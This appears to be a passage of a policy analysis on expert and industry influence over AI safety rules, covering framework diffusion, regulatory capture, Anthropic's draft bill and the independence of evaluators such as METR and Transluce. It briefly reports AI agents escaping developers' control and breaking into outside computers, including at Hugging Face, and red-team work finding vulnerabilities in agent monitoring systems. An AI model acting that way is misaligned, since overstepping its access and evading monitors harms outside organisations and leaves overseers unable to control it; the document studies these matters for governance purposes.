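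This is much better evidence of influence than a correlation between tied firms. It still depends on the assumption that the law affected the other firms through their directors rather than, say, through a law firm that advised both companies. The role of the governance committee makes the directors the more likely channel. The practices in this study protected managers from shareholders, so it also shows that well-connected people can spread practices that aren't good for everyone.

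California's SB 53 might allow a similar study, because it requires only large developers to publish a framework. A researcher could test whether smaller developers that already shared an adviser with a large one were more likely than others to publish a framework after the law passed. However, most of the large developers had published frameworks before then, so the law may have changed their behaviour too little for much to spread to smaller developers.

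### Comparing drafts and assigning people at random

Researchers can compare a standards committee's drafts from before and after an expert joined. They should also compare clauses on the expert's subject with clauses on other subjects. If only the clauses on the expert's subject changed, and they moved towards something the expert had proposed in public, the expert's influence is a likely explanation. Zhu's collection of 43 framework versions, including files that companies replaced without a new version number, allows similar comparisons of company policies.

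A change that follows a request may still have another cause, and officials may acknowledge a request without acting on it. Tran and colleagues discuss Love's study of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court. An acknowledgement is therefore weak evidence of influence unless the text also changed.

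Random assignment would deal with most of these problems. If a set of working groups had more qualified volunteers than places, a standards body could choose members by lot. The people selected would resemble the other volunteers on average, and consistent differences between the groups' drafts would probably come from who their members were. This would take many working groups and be hard to arrange on JTC 21, where each national body appoints its own experts.

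Something close to a random experiment happened by accident at the Internet Engineering Task Force. Between 2000 and 2003, its overworked staff sometimes replaced authors' names with "et al." in the emails announcing new proposals. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) compared proposals where this hid a high-status author, meaning someone who had chaired a working group, with proposals where it hid anyone else. Hiding a chair's name reduced a proposal's chance of publication more. The paper estimated that names explained up to two-thirds of high-status authors' advantage, and the later journal version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, estimates up to three-quarters.

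Readers could still find the missing names by opening the proposal. But about 80 new or revised documents arrived each week, averaging 23 pages, and a familiar name probably helped people decide what to read. Proposals with visible high-status names received more discussion and went through more revisions. The effect disappeared for proposals a working group had already commissioned, which received attention anyway. So a prominent expert can affect a standard partly by getting people to read a draft, and the expert's name may matter less once a committee has taken on the work.

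Researchers can also randomise who receives an idea first. Wu and colleagues applied their methods to a randomised trial in Honduras that promoted multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water. METR could similarly offer help to a random half of the companies that have no safety policy. With so few companies left, the result would probably be inconclusive, but it would be easier to interpret than a comparison between companies that asked for help and those that didn't.

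### Which claims about AI standards hold up

Since large samples are impossible, the best evidence about AI standards will often come from process tracing, a method Haas recommended that reconstructs a decision in detail. It can rule out an expert's influence on the text of a policy by showing that the expert first met the company after the policy was finished. It can also uncover evidence that is difficult to explain without influence, such as an internal draft in which managers replace their own wording with the expert's and say why. The method is weaker at showing what would have happened without the expert, because a company that took an expert's wording might have adopted a similar rule anyway.

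| Claim | Best evidence | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Christiano helped shape Anthropic's first policy | Both organisations acknowledge contact that predates METR's published proposal | Well, for the content of the policy |
| The Seoul deadline affected when companies published | Seven of twelve frameworks appeared within about two weeks, around the summit | Well, for the timing |
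| Requests from Google and Microsoft made the discrimination assessment optional in the EU code | The change appeared in the draft after their identical requests | Partly, since the company policies that served as models also left discrimination out |
| Ties to safety researchers led later companies to adopt frameworks | Many adopters had such ties | Association only |
| Shared contributors carried ideas between the EU code and the California report | The same people worked on both in the same months | Association only |
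| Seats on several national committees let large companies change EU standards | Interviews with participants | Plausible, but untested across standards |

The claim about Anthropic's first policy comes closest to showing that cross-membership and expert advice affected a standard. But Anthropic might have adopted a policy even without METR. Government pressure was growing by then, and the company's founders were already worried about catastrophic risk, which is the kind of shared trait that Shalizi and Thomas warn about. There is therefore a stronger case that METR influenced the policy's design than that it influenced the decision to have one.

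Researchers could next investigate when each later adopter began drafting its framework, whom it consulted and which versions it rejected. If a company began before the Seoul summit and used METR's examples, that would support the case for expert influence. If it assembled its framework from published policies in January 2025, that would suggest that the deadline and imitation were enough to explain adoption.

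The claim about the EU code and the California report needs a different test. Both texts favour disclosure and incident reporting, but so did many people who worked on neither. To show that the overlap in contributors mattered, a researcher would need to find a distinctive idea that appeared in an early draft of one text and entered the other after a shared contributor proposed it.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a well-placed person is not always enough to get a standard adopted. The American companies that wanted the EU to use it had a finished document and a Microsoft editor who had worked on both committees, but JTC 21 still rewrote the standard.

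## When does commercial interest undermine expert advice?

Commercial interest undermines expert advice when experts would say the same thing whatever the evidence showed, or when officials hear mainly from experts whose honest opinions happen to suit a company. The American companies that wanted the EU to use ISO/IEC 42001 stood to gain from a standard they already knew, but this doesn't show that their engineers gave bad advice. An engineer who had spent years on the document could sincerely have thought it was the best one available.

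### Four routes from interest to advice

The oldest account of how commercial interest undermines expert advice is financial. In 1971 the economist George Stigler concluded that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Companies can do this because a rule often benefits a few firms a lot and costs each of many customers only a little. Suppose a licensing rule costs 50 million customers $3 a year each and brings five firms $20 million each. The customers lose more in total than the firms gain, but no customer has much reason to fight over $3. The firms can afford lobbyists, donations to politicians, and fees or future jobs for experts.

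Companies can control the information regulators receive without paying anyone. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described one method, information capture, in which companies swamp regulators with technical material. Companies can also withhold information that regulators need. A regulator may end up with a misleading picture even if everything a company submits is true.

Commercial interest can undermine advice in a third way, through identity and status. James Kwak, a law professor, called this cultural capture and used it to explain why American financial regulators were so sympathetic to banks before the 2008 crisis. Even when they expect no reward, regulators may adopt an industry's assumptions because they identify with its staff, know them socially, or think its experts are cleverer than its critics.

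The last route is selection, in which a company hires, funds or promotes people because of what they already believe. In an interview reported in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a former congressional staffer said that companies can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs", so they don't need to pay anyone to change sides. They can invite such people onto advisory boards, endow their professorships or pay for time away from teaching.

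The selection of researchers for funding can distort expert advice even if every expert is honest and nobody changes their mind. Imagine 100 researchers, half of whom think current safety tests are good enough to rely on. A company funds 20 of these optimists and five of the sceptics. Each funded researcher writes three papers a year and each of the others writes one. The optimists then produce 90 papers and the sceptics 60, so an official who reads the literature will find that 60% of the papers come from optimists, who make up only half the researchers. The company may not have intended this imbalance, because people who think its work is too dangerous are unlikely to apply for its money.

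A declaration of interests would show who paid the 25 researchers, but not what the literature would have looked like without the money. The researchers are all sincere, so questioning their sincerity would not help either.

### Bank regulators and the Basel rules

Experts can also agree on a rule for reasons that have little to do with shared knowledge. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors from leading industrial countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer. A bank needed $8 million of capital to lend $100 million to ordinary companies, $4 million to lend the same amount in home mortgages, and none to lend it to the government of a rich country.

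Ethan Kapstein argued in *Between Power and Purpose* (1992) that the committee was not an epistemic community, even though its members were specialists who met regularly and reached a common policy. They worked for national authorities, and domestic politics strongly influenced what they wanted. After the debt crisis of 1982, the US Congress demanded that American banks hold more capital. The banks objected that foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones, could lend more cheaply because they held less, so American regulators needed other countries to adopt similar rules.

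In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint standard for bank capital. Since foreign banks could hardly stay out of both New York and London, other countries had a strong reason to negotiate. The final agreement let banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital, which particularly helped Japanese banks. No accepted theory showed that 45% was the right share, or that 8% was a better minimum capital ratio than 7% or 9%.

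The agreement may have made banks safer. Commercial interest and market power explain its timing and some of its terms better than shared causal beliefs do, but we cannot judge from them whether it was a good rule. The same caution applies if testers from several AI companies and government institutes agree on an evaluation method. Their agreement is better evidence that the method works if they reached it before anyone knew whose models would pass.

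### Measured effects in medicine and public health

Medicine has the best measurements of how sponsorship affects research, because thousands of drug studies address similar questions and disclose who paid. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report results in favour of the sponsor's product, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, we would expect about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies to have them.

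The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But even with well-run trials, a company can make its drug look better by comparing it with a weak alternative or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Companies may also prefer to pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, so some of the 27% may not be bias. Conclusions matched results less often in the sponsored studies, which is harder to explain without bias.

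Evidence on public rulemaking is more mixed. Tran and colleagues describe research by Lauber and others, who found that industry commenters in public health consultations cited their own evidence more often than other commenters did. Hemmerich and others found that opponents of American tobacco rules relied more than supporters on sources with conflicts of interest or without peer review. Early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than others on final rules, but later studies with more data found that they did.

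Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI safety advice. The drug studies suggest what to look for, but their figures do not transfer directly, because AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of a drug trial and often choose their own measure of success.

### Interviews from early 2024

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues carried out 17 interviews about industry influence on American AI policy. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with people who worked in Europe. No interviewee worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which were most relevant.

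| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, computing power and partnerships | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Using technical or social prestige | 7 |
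| Media capture | Influencing what the press reports | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money or favours to politicians | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending more material than officials can assess | 1 |

The channels we would expect from Stigler's theory were not the most common. Donations and gifts were identified as important at the time in only four interviews. Wagner's overload came up only once. No interviewee said that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance, though several thought politicians were impressed by technology executives.

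Some examples could fit more than one route. Two experts independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had been critical of the technology industry. He joined the French developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. According to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), he was a shareholder as well as an adviser. Money could explain his position, but so could a sincere wish for France to have a successful AI company.

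The interviews are early evidence of what worried informed people. The sample was small and not random, the table of channels may have prompted some answers, and no general-purpose AI rules were yet in force in the United States or Europe. The number of people who mentioned a channel also does not measure how much it changes policy. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would often disagree about which outcomes were against the public interest. Most did not think American policy had been captured.

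### Later work on AI safety and regulation

Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, and that powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. The paper does not measure whether this has happened. Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) raises nearly the opposite concern, that companies use safety research to avoid binding rules.

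Yew and Judge's main example is an argument about evaluations. Developers' frontier safety policies are based on the idea that evaluations can show when a model has become dangerous. Yet when California was considering SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the science of evaluation was so new that legislators should not be too prescriptive too early. OpenAI had told American officials in 2023 that the science was "nascent" and that they should help it mature. Yew and Judge describe a loop in which companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to justify voluntary policies but too immature for law, and the research meant to improve evaluations makes the voluntary policies look more credible.

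A safety test can give good reason to investigate a model even if it raises too many false alarms to justify penalizing the company. Researchers with no product to sell have also doubted that current tests are reliable, and Anthropic's later trouble with ambiguous results suggests that its caution about them had some basis. A company would be inconsistent if it relied on a test to show that its model was safe to release and then told a regulator that the same test proved nothing. Yew and Judge argue that a safety technique can work and still help a company avoid regulation.

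Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, searched for them by hand in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and found 249 instances. The most common types were attempts to influence public debate and knowledge, and efforts to get around existing laws. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires less of it. The researchers say their study does not measure how much capture occurs. It also depends on what journalists could find out, so lobbying probably appears more often than the quiet selection of sympathetic experts.

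AI companies have also called for evidence-based policy, but Tran and colleagues found that businesses cite relatively little evidence in their comments to regulators. The calls may still be sincere, but the finding is a reason to ask what evidence a company has in mind and whether it would accept a rule once that evidence was available.

### Do safety rules favour incumbents?

Many critics suspect that large AI companies want safety rules because the rules would hurt smaller competitors. The economic reasoning is sound. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but only 0.2% for one that earns $10 billion. People can campaign for such rules without knowing or caring about this effect. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, calls AI safety advocates the "Baptists" in the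 theory of bootleggers and Baptists, which is named after the supporters of bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally.

The industry has often acted as if safety rules would hurt it. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes how large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, which covered only the biggest companies and the most advanced models. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about weak or absent regulation, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One of the three thought regulatory barriers made little difference when training a model could already cost a billion dollars.

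Anthropic's proposals for a federal law are a test case. Its June 2026 framework called for compulsory independent testing and government power to block dangerous models. Quartz (2026) reported that it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. In October, *Politico* revealed that Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft bill based on the framework. The bill differs from the framework in important ways.

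| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangers** | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development | The first three only, as grounds for blocking a model |
| **Power to block** | Government can block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks | Only the Commerce Department can act, by asking a federal judge, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
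| **State laws** | Congress should override them only with a law at least as strong as the framework | Overrides some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

The details of the draft come from CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The condition on state laws comes from an Anthropic statement in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

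A start-up would fall below the framework's thresholds, while Anthropic would have to pay for the testing, so these proposals fit poorly with the claim that incumbents want rules to crush small rivals. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over other large developers if it already did most of what the law required. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to spend money to catch up.

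A more plausible worry is that the draft protects all large developers, including Anthropic, from stricter government action. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this charge in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against it than that the government would be unable to enforce them against everyone. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) pointed out that, under the draft, the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. It also reported that Anthropic had spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

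Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than its rivals had. He also found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives, mainly because the draft gave officials little power to write detailed rules or to shut a model down in an emergency. But he saw an honest reason to limit those powers, since a president who disliked a particular company could abuse them. Anthropic had experience of this risk, as the government had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Someone at Anthropic could therefore support the limits out of self-interest, principle or both.

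Bullock also found that the draft was stricter than the FRONTIER Act in some ways. The draft would keep auditors working with a developer continuously and give them better access to information, which would be inconvenient for Anthropic. The June framework had said that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. By contrast, Ball (2025) proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers who accept outside certification be protected from claims over customers' misuse. A company acting only in its own interest would probably have asked for something closer to Ball's plan.

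*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino wrote that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not limit other regulation. He said Anthropic would revise the section on state laws to leave states a clearer role, for instance in setting standards for evaluators.

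This is a reasonable account of how bills get passed, but it does not fully answer the criticism. The evidence of danger grew between June and October. AI agents escaped their developers' control in several incidents, and in September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Yet Anthropic's draft asked for less than its framework had on blocking models and on state laws, and both changes favoured the company. Political compromise may well explain the changes, but that would be easier to believe if Anthropic itself had published the draft and said what it had given up.

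### Open-weight models

The argument that regulation favors incumbents is stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a law required developers to prevent misuse after release, a company selling access through its own servers would find it difficult to comply, and one that had given the weights away might find it impossible. Such a law might therefore remove a cheaper competitor, even if its text did not mention competition.

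Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. It cites an estimate by Mozilla that such models were only about four months behind the leading closed ones. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, found the timing of calls to slow AI development "very suspicious", but thought the companies had real safety concerns as well as commercial ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute agreed that many of these views were sincere, but warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

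As open-weight models become more capable, they become both more dangerous and more competitive, so a company would start to worry about them at about the same time whether its concern was safety or profit. The timing of its warnings is therefore weak evidence of its motive. Whatever the motive, people do remove the safeguards from downloaded models and share the altered versions. Catherine Flick, an ethicist at the University of Staffordshire, thinks the potential harm from this outweighs the benefit to security researchers.

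Companies have used the opposite argument when it suited them. According to Yew and Judge, Google told the EU that open-source software was vital to innovation and should fall outside the AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked California for exceptions to SB 1047 so that responsible developers could keep releasing open models. Each company's opinion of open models tends to match its business, which is a reason to seek advice from people who have studied the question and sell neither open nor closed models.

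Comparing how a company treats similar cases would be more informative. A closed-model developer that worries about missing safeguards should raise the same concern about American open-weight models as about Chinese ones. It should also accept equally strict rules for its own systems if they are just as dangerous. OpenAI's own agents, for example, broke into outside computers in July.

### When a belief is both profitable and true

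An expert's interest in a conclusion affects how much we learn from hearing the expert support it, though it doesn't make the conclusion false. Suppose we think a proposed safety rule has a 50% chance of working. A disinterested expert would support it 80% of the time if it works and 20% of the time if it doesn't, so her support should raise our confidence to 80%. An expert whose employer would profit from the rule might support it 95% of the time if it works and 60% of the time if it doesn't, so his support should raise our confidence only to about 61%.

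His opposition would be stronger evidence than hers that the rule will fail. He would oppose it in 40% of the cases where it fails and only 5% of those where it works, so his opposition should make us about 89% confident of failure, compared with 80% for hers. This is why the industry scientists who stuck to their conclusions about ozone, against their companies' immediate interests, were such persuasive witnesses.

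Companies that support costly rules can claim the same kind of credit, but only if those rules cost them more than the laws they would otherwise face. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes regular risk reports and independent evaluators, which go beyond what California and New York already require. These requirements are expensive for Anthropic compared with no new law, but they might be cheap compared with the FRONTIER Act or a patchwork of stricter state laws. A company that expects regulation anyway can support the version it dislikes least, and outsiders seldom know which laws it thinks are likely.

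### Warning signs

Haas expected genuine experts to revise or withdraw their advice when the evidence went against it. The signs below apply that idea to advisers with a commercial stake. Most of these signs have innocent explanations, so several together are much stronger evidence that commercial interest is affecting the advice than one alone.

- The adviser's position changes soon after a new job, grant or competitor arrives, and no new evidence explains it. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is a hard case, because disappointing evidence and rising costs arrived together.
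- The adviser accepts a test when it supports releasing a product and rejects the same test when a regulator wants to use it.
- Warnings about a danger cover competitors' products but not equally dangerous products of the adviser's own employer.
- A company supports regulation in public and opposes it in private. Wei and colleagues found reports that many AI companies did this, and leaked drafts and lobbying papers are often the only way to check.
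- A proposal loses its costly parts on the way from a public statement to a legal text, and the company does not say what it gave up or why.
- The adviser will not say in advance what result would change the advice. Someone who calls the science too immature for a law, for example, should be able to describe what mature science would look like.
- Every expert whom a company funds or recommends already agreed with it beforehand. Comparing their earlier publications with those of similar researchers who received nothing would reveal this, even if none of them ever changed their mind.

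## How independent are AI evaluators and scientific panels?

Third-party evaluators test AI developers' models or review their safety practices, while scientific panels tell governments what researchers know about the risks. Officials rely on both because neither sells AI models. But an evaluator can usually examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and many people who know enough to serve on a panel have ties to AI companies or their backers.

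### What evaluators need from developers

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an estimate that only a few dozen organisations worldwide test AI models for safety. METR studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, and Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers.

The access an evaluator needs depends on the question. Using a finished model may be enough to find out whether it can help with a cyberattack. But to find out whether a company would notice a misbehaving agent, the evaluator has to examine the company's monitoring systems and talk to the staff who run them.

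The developer also decides how long the evaluator gets. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that evaluators often need 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies have all the bargaining power and that only a law could change this.

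An evaluator that refuses a company's money still depends on the company's goodwill. METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies because they give it access to unreleased models and free use of their products. This doesn't show that METR softens its findings, but a company could punish it for a harsh report by withdrawing these benefits.

### Who pays Transluce and METR

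Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates models and builds tools for overseeing them, publishes unusually exact figures on its funding. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money was donated without restrictions on its use. METR also relies mainly on donations, but it does not accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

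| | Transluce | METR |
|---|---|---|
| **Money from AI companies** | None in 2025, though its policy allows it | None accepted |
| **Money from their employees** | 38% of revenue in 2025 | Not accepted |
| **Free computing or model use** | Allowed, and disclosed in the research that uses it | Significant free use of companies' models |
| **Conflicts among staff** | Bars people with a significant stake in a developer from evaluating its systems | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports |

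Anthropic can't make its employees' donations depend on a favourable report, and a donor who works there may well want tough evaluations. But losing 32% of its revenue would hurt Transluce badly, and many of these donors probably own shares in Anthropic. Transluce also counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so the 32% would exclude a gift from someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier with a large shareholding.

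Transluce's rule on staff covers anyone who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant. When it publishes findings about a system, it also discloses whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or their employees. Including competitors makes sense, since an evaluator with donors at Anthropic might be harsher on OpenAI as well as gentler on Anthropic. Recusal can address a conflict from one person's shares, but it can't resolve one that comes from the organisation's funding, because that funding pays all the staff.

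METR has become stricter over time. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual company employees, but not from senior decision makers, as long as the donations made up no more than half of its funding. Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote separately that she had sold all her OpenAI shares to minimise any real or perceived conflict of interest. When she left the company, she signed a non-disparagement agreement, though she never thought OpenAI could use it to stop her from saying something true. OpenAI later told her that it would release her from it.

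METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the British government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. With that much money, it could probably keep working if it offended a donor, but not if it lost access to developers' models. The policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) covers its funding and its dealings with developers as well as developers' secrets, so some details of these relationships may stay private.

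### Bak-Coleman's map

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) mapped the ties around the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. Bak-Coleman found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also give to charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked readers how they would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had a name like "Cleaner Futures".

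Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to make the map, says it is not exhaustive, and asks readers to report mistakes. Some of the links are easy to check. Transluce's own figures confirm that AI company employees support it. Bak-Coleman gives Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, as an example of overlapping roles. The Forum's open letter of September 2026 also lists him as co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Epoch AI's *Our funding* shows the same kind of charitable support for a research group that builds AI benchmarks. In October 2026 alone, Epoch AI received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation that Karnofsky co-founded.

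These links are real but differ in strength. A direct tie exists when a company or its employees give an evaluator money or free computing. A second-order tie runs through a third party, as when an investor in the company funds a charity that funds the evaluator. Suppose a donor worth $10 billion has 5% of it in an AI company, and a bad evaluation cuts the company's value by 2%. The donor loses $10 million, or 0.1% of the fortune. An employee with 90% of her savings in the company's shares would lose 1.8% of her savings, a proportional loss 18 times as large. The employee therefore has a stronger financial reason to want a favorable report, although the donor may supply far more of the evaluator's budget.

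Shared beliefs could matter more than money in second-order ties. A charity that worries about AI catastrophe will tend to support evaluators who share the worry, and this selection could make the field too alarmed. Critics separately fear that evaluators will go easy on Anthropic. Both problems could occur together if an evaluator exaggerated the danger of AI in general but trusted Anthropic more than its rivals.

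One way to test for favouritism is to compare how an evaluator treats different companies. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and had also found new vulnerabilities. METR was evidently willing to publish faults in both companies' systems, but someone without ties to either company would have to judge whether the two reports described equally serious faults in equally strong terms.

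The evaluators' policies partly address Bak-Coleman's criticism. METR takes no money from AI companies or their employees, and Transluce discloses how much it takes from such employees. But METR's rule does not cover investors, and critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned METR's ties to both Anthropic's staff and its investors, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses the safety of systems, offered a more general defence, telling NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

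Bak-Coleman expected some of these replies and considered them beside the point, because he was asking whether the public could reasonably trust the arrangement. He quoted a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, based on whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many people probably wouldn't trust an assessment materially less because of a donor three steps removed from a company, but more of them might if an evaluator shared a house with someone on the team under review.

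### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside companies, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access similar to that of employees. He compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made the same promise.

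Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. He also thought METR was too small for the job and too close to the company. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that houses some of those companies' staff. Gyges is right that METR cannot do what a bank supervisor does, but it can still tell the public what it finds if the company lets it publish.

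In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter dated 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations called for several evaluators at each company, with the same access as the company's senior risk staff and protection from retaliation. Under their proposal, the company could remove sensitive details from a report but could not control its conclusions. An evaluator should have no other significant business with the company, and no payment should depend on the evaluator's findings.

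On the same day, Anthropic announced an embedded partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. AFP reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the partnership over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. A critical report could therefore reduce Accenture's sales, which is the kind of conflict the letter was meant to prevent. Some of the signatories had an interest too, since they work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which might otherwise get the work.

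METR's arrangement at Anthropic is much closer to the letter. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, by 15 October six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted material. In the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

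OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its published principles for outside assessors give the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding that a company broke a promise.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

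- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish what it finds.

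Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners but had not kept Altman's promise of employee-like access.

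### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

The limits on talking to staff attracted more attention because of a dispute the month before. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the break-in by OpenAI's own agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had allowed METR and Redwood Research to examine its internal records of the incident, and Korbak was its main technical contact with METR.

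Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

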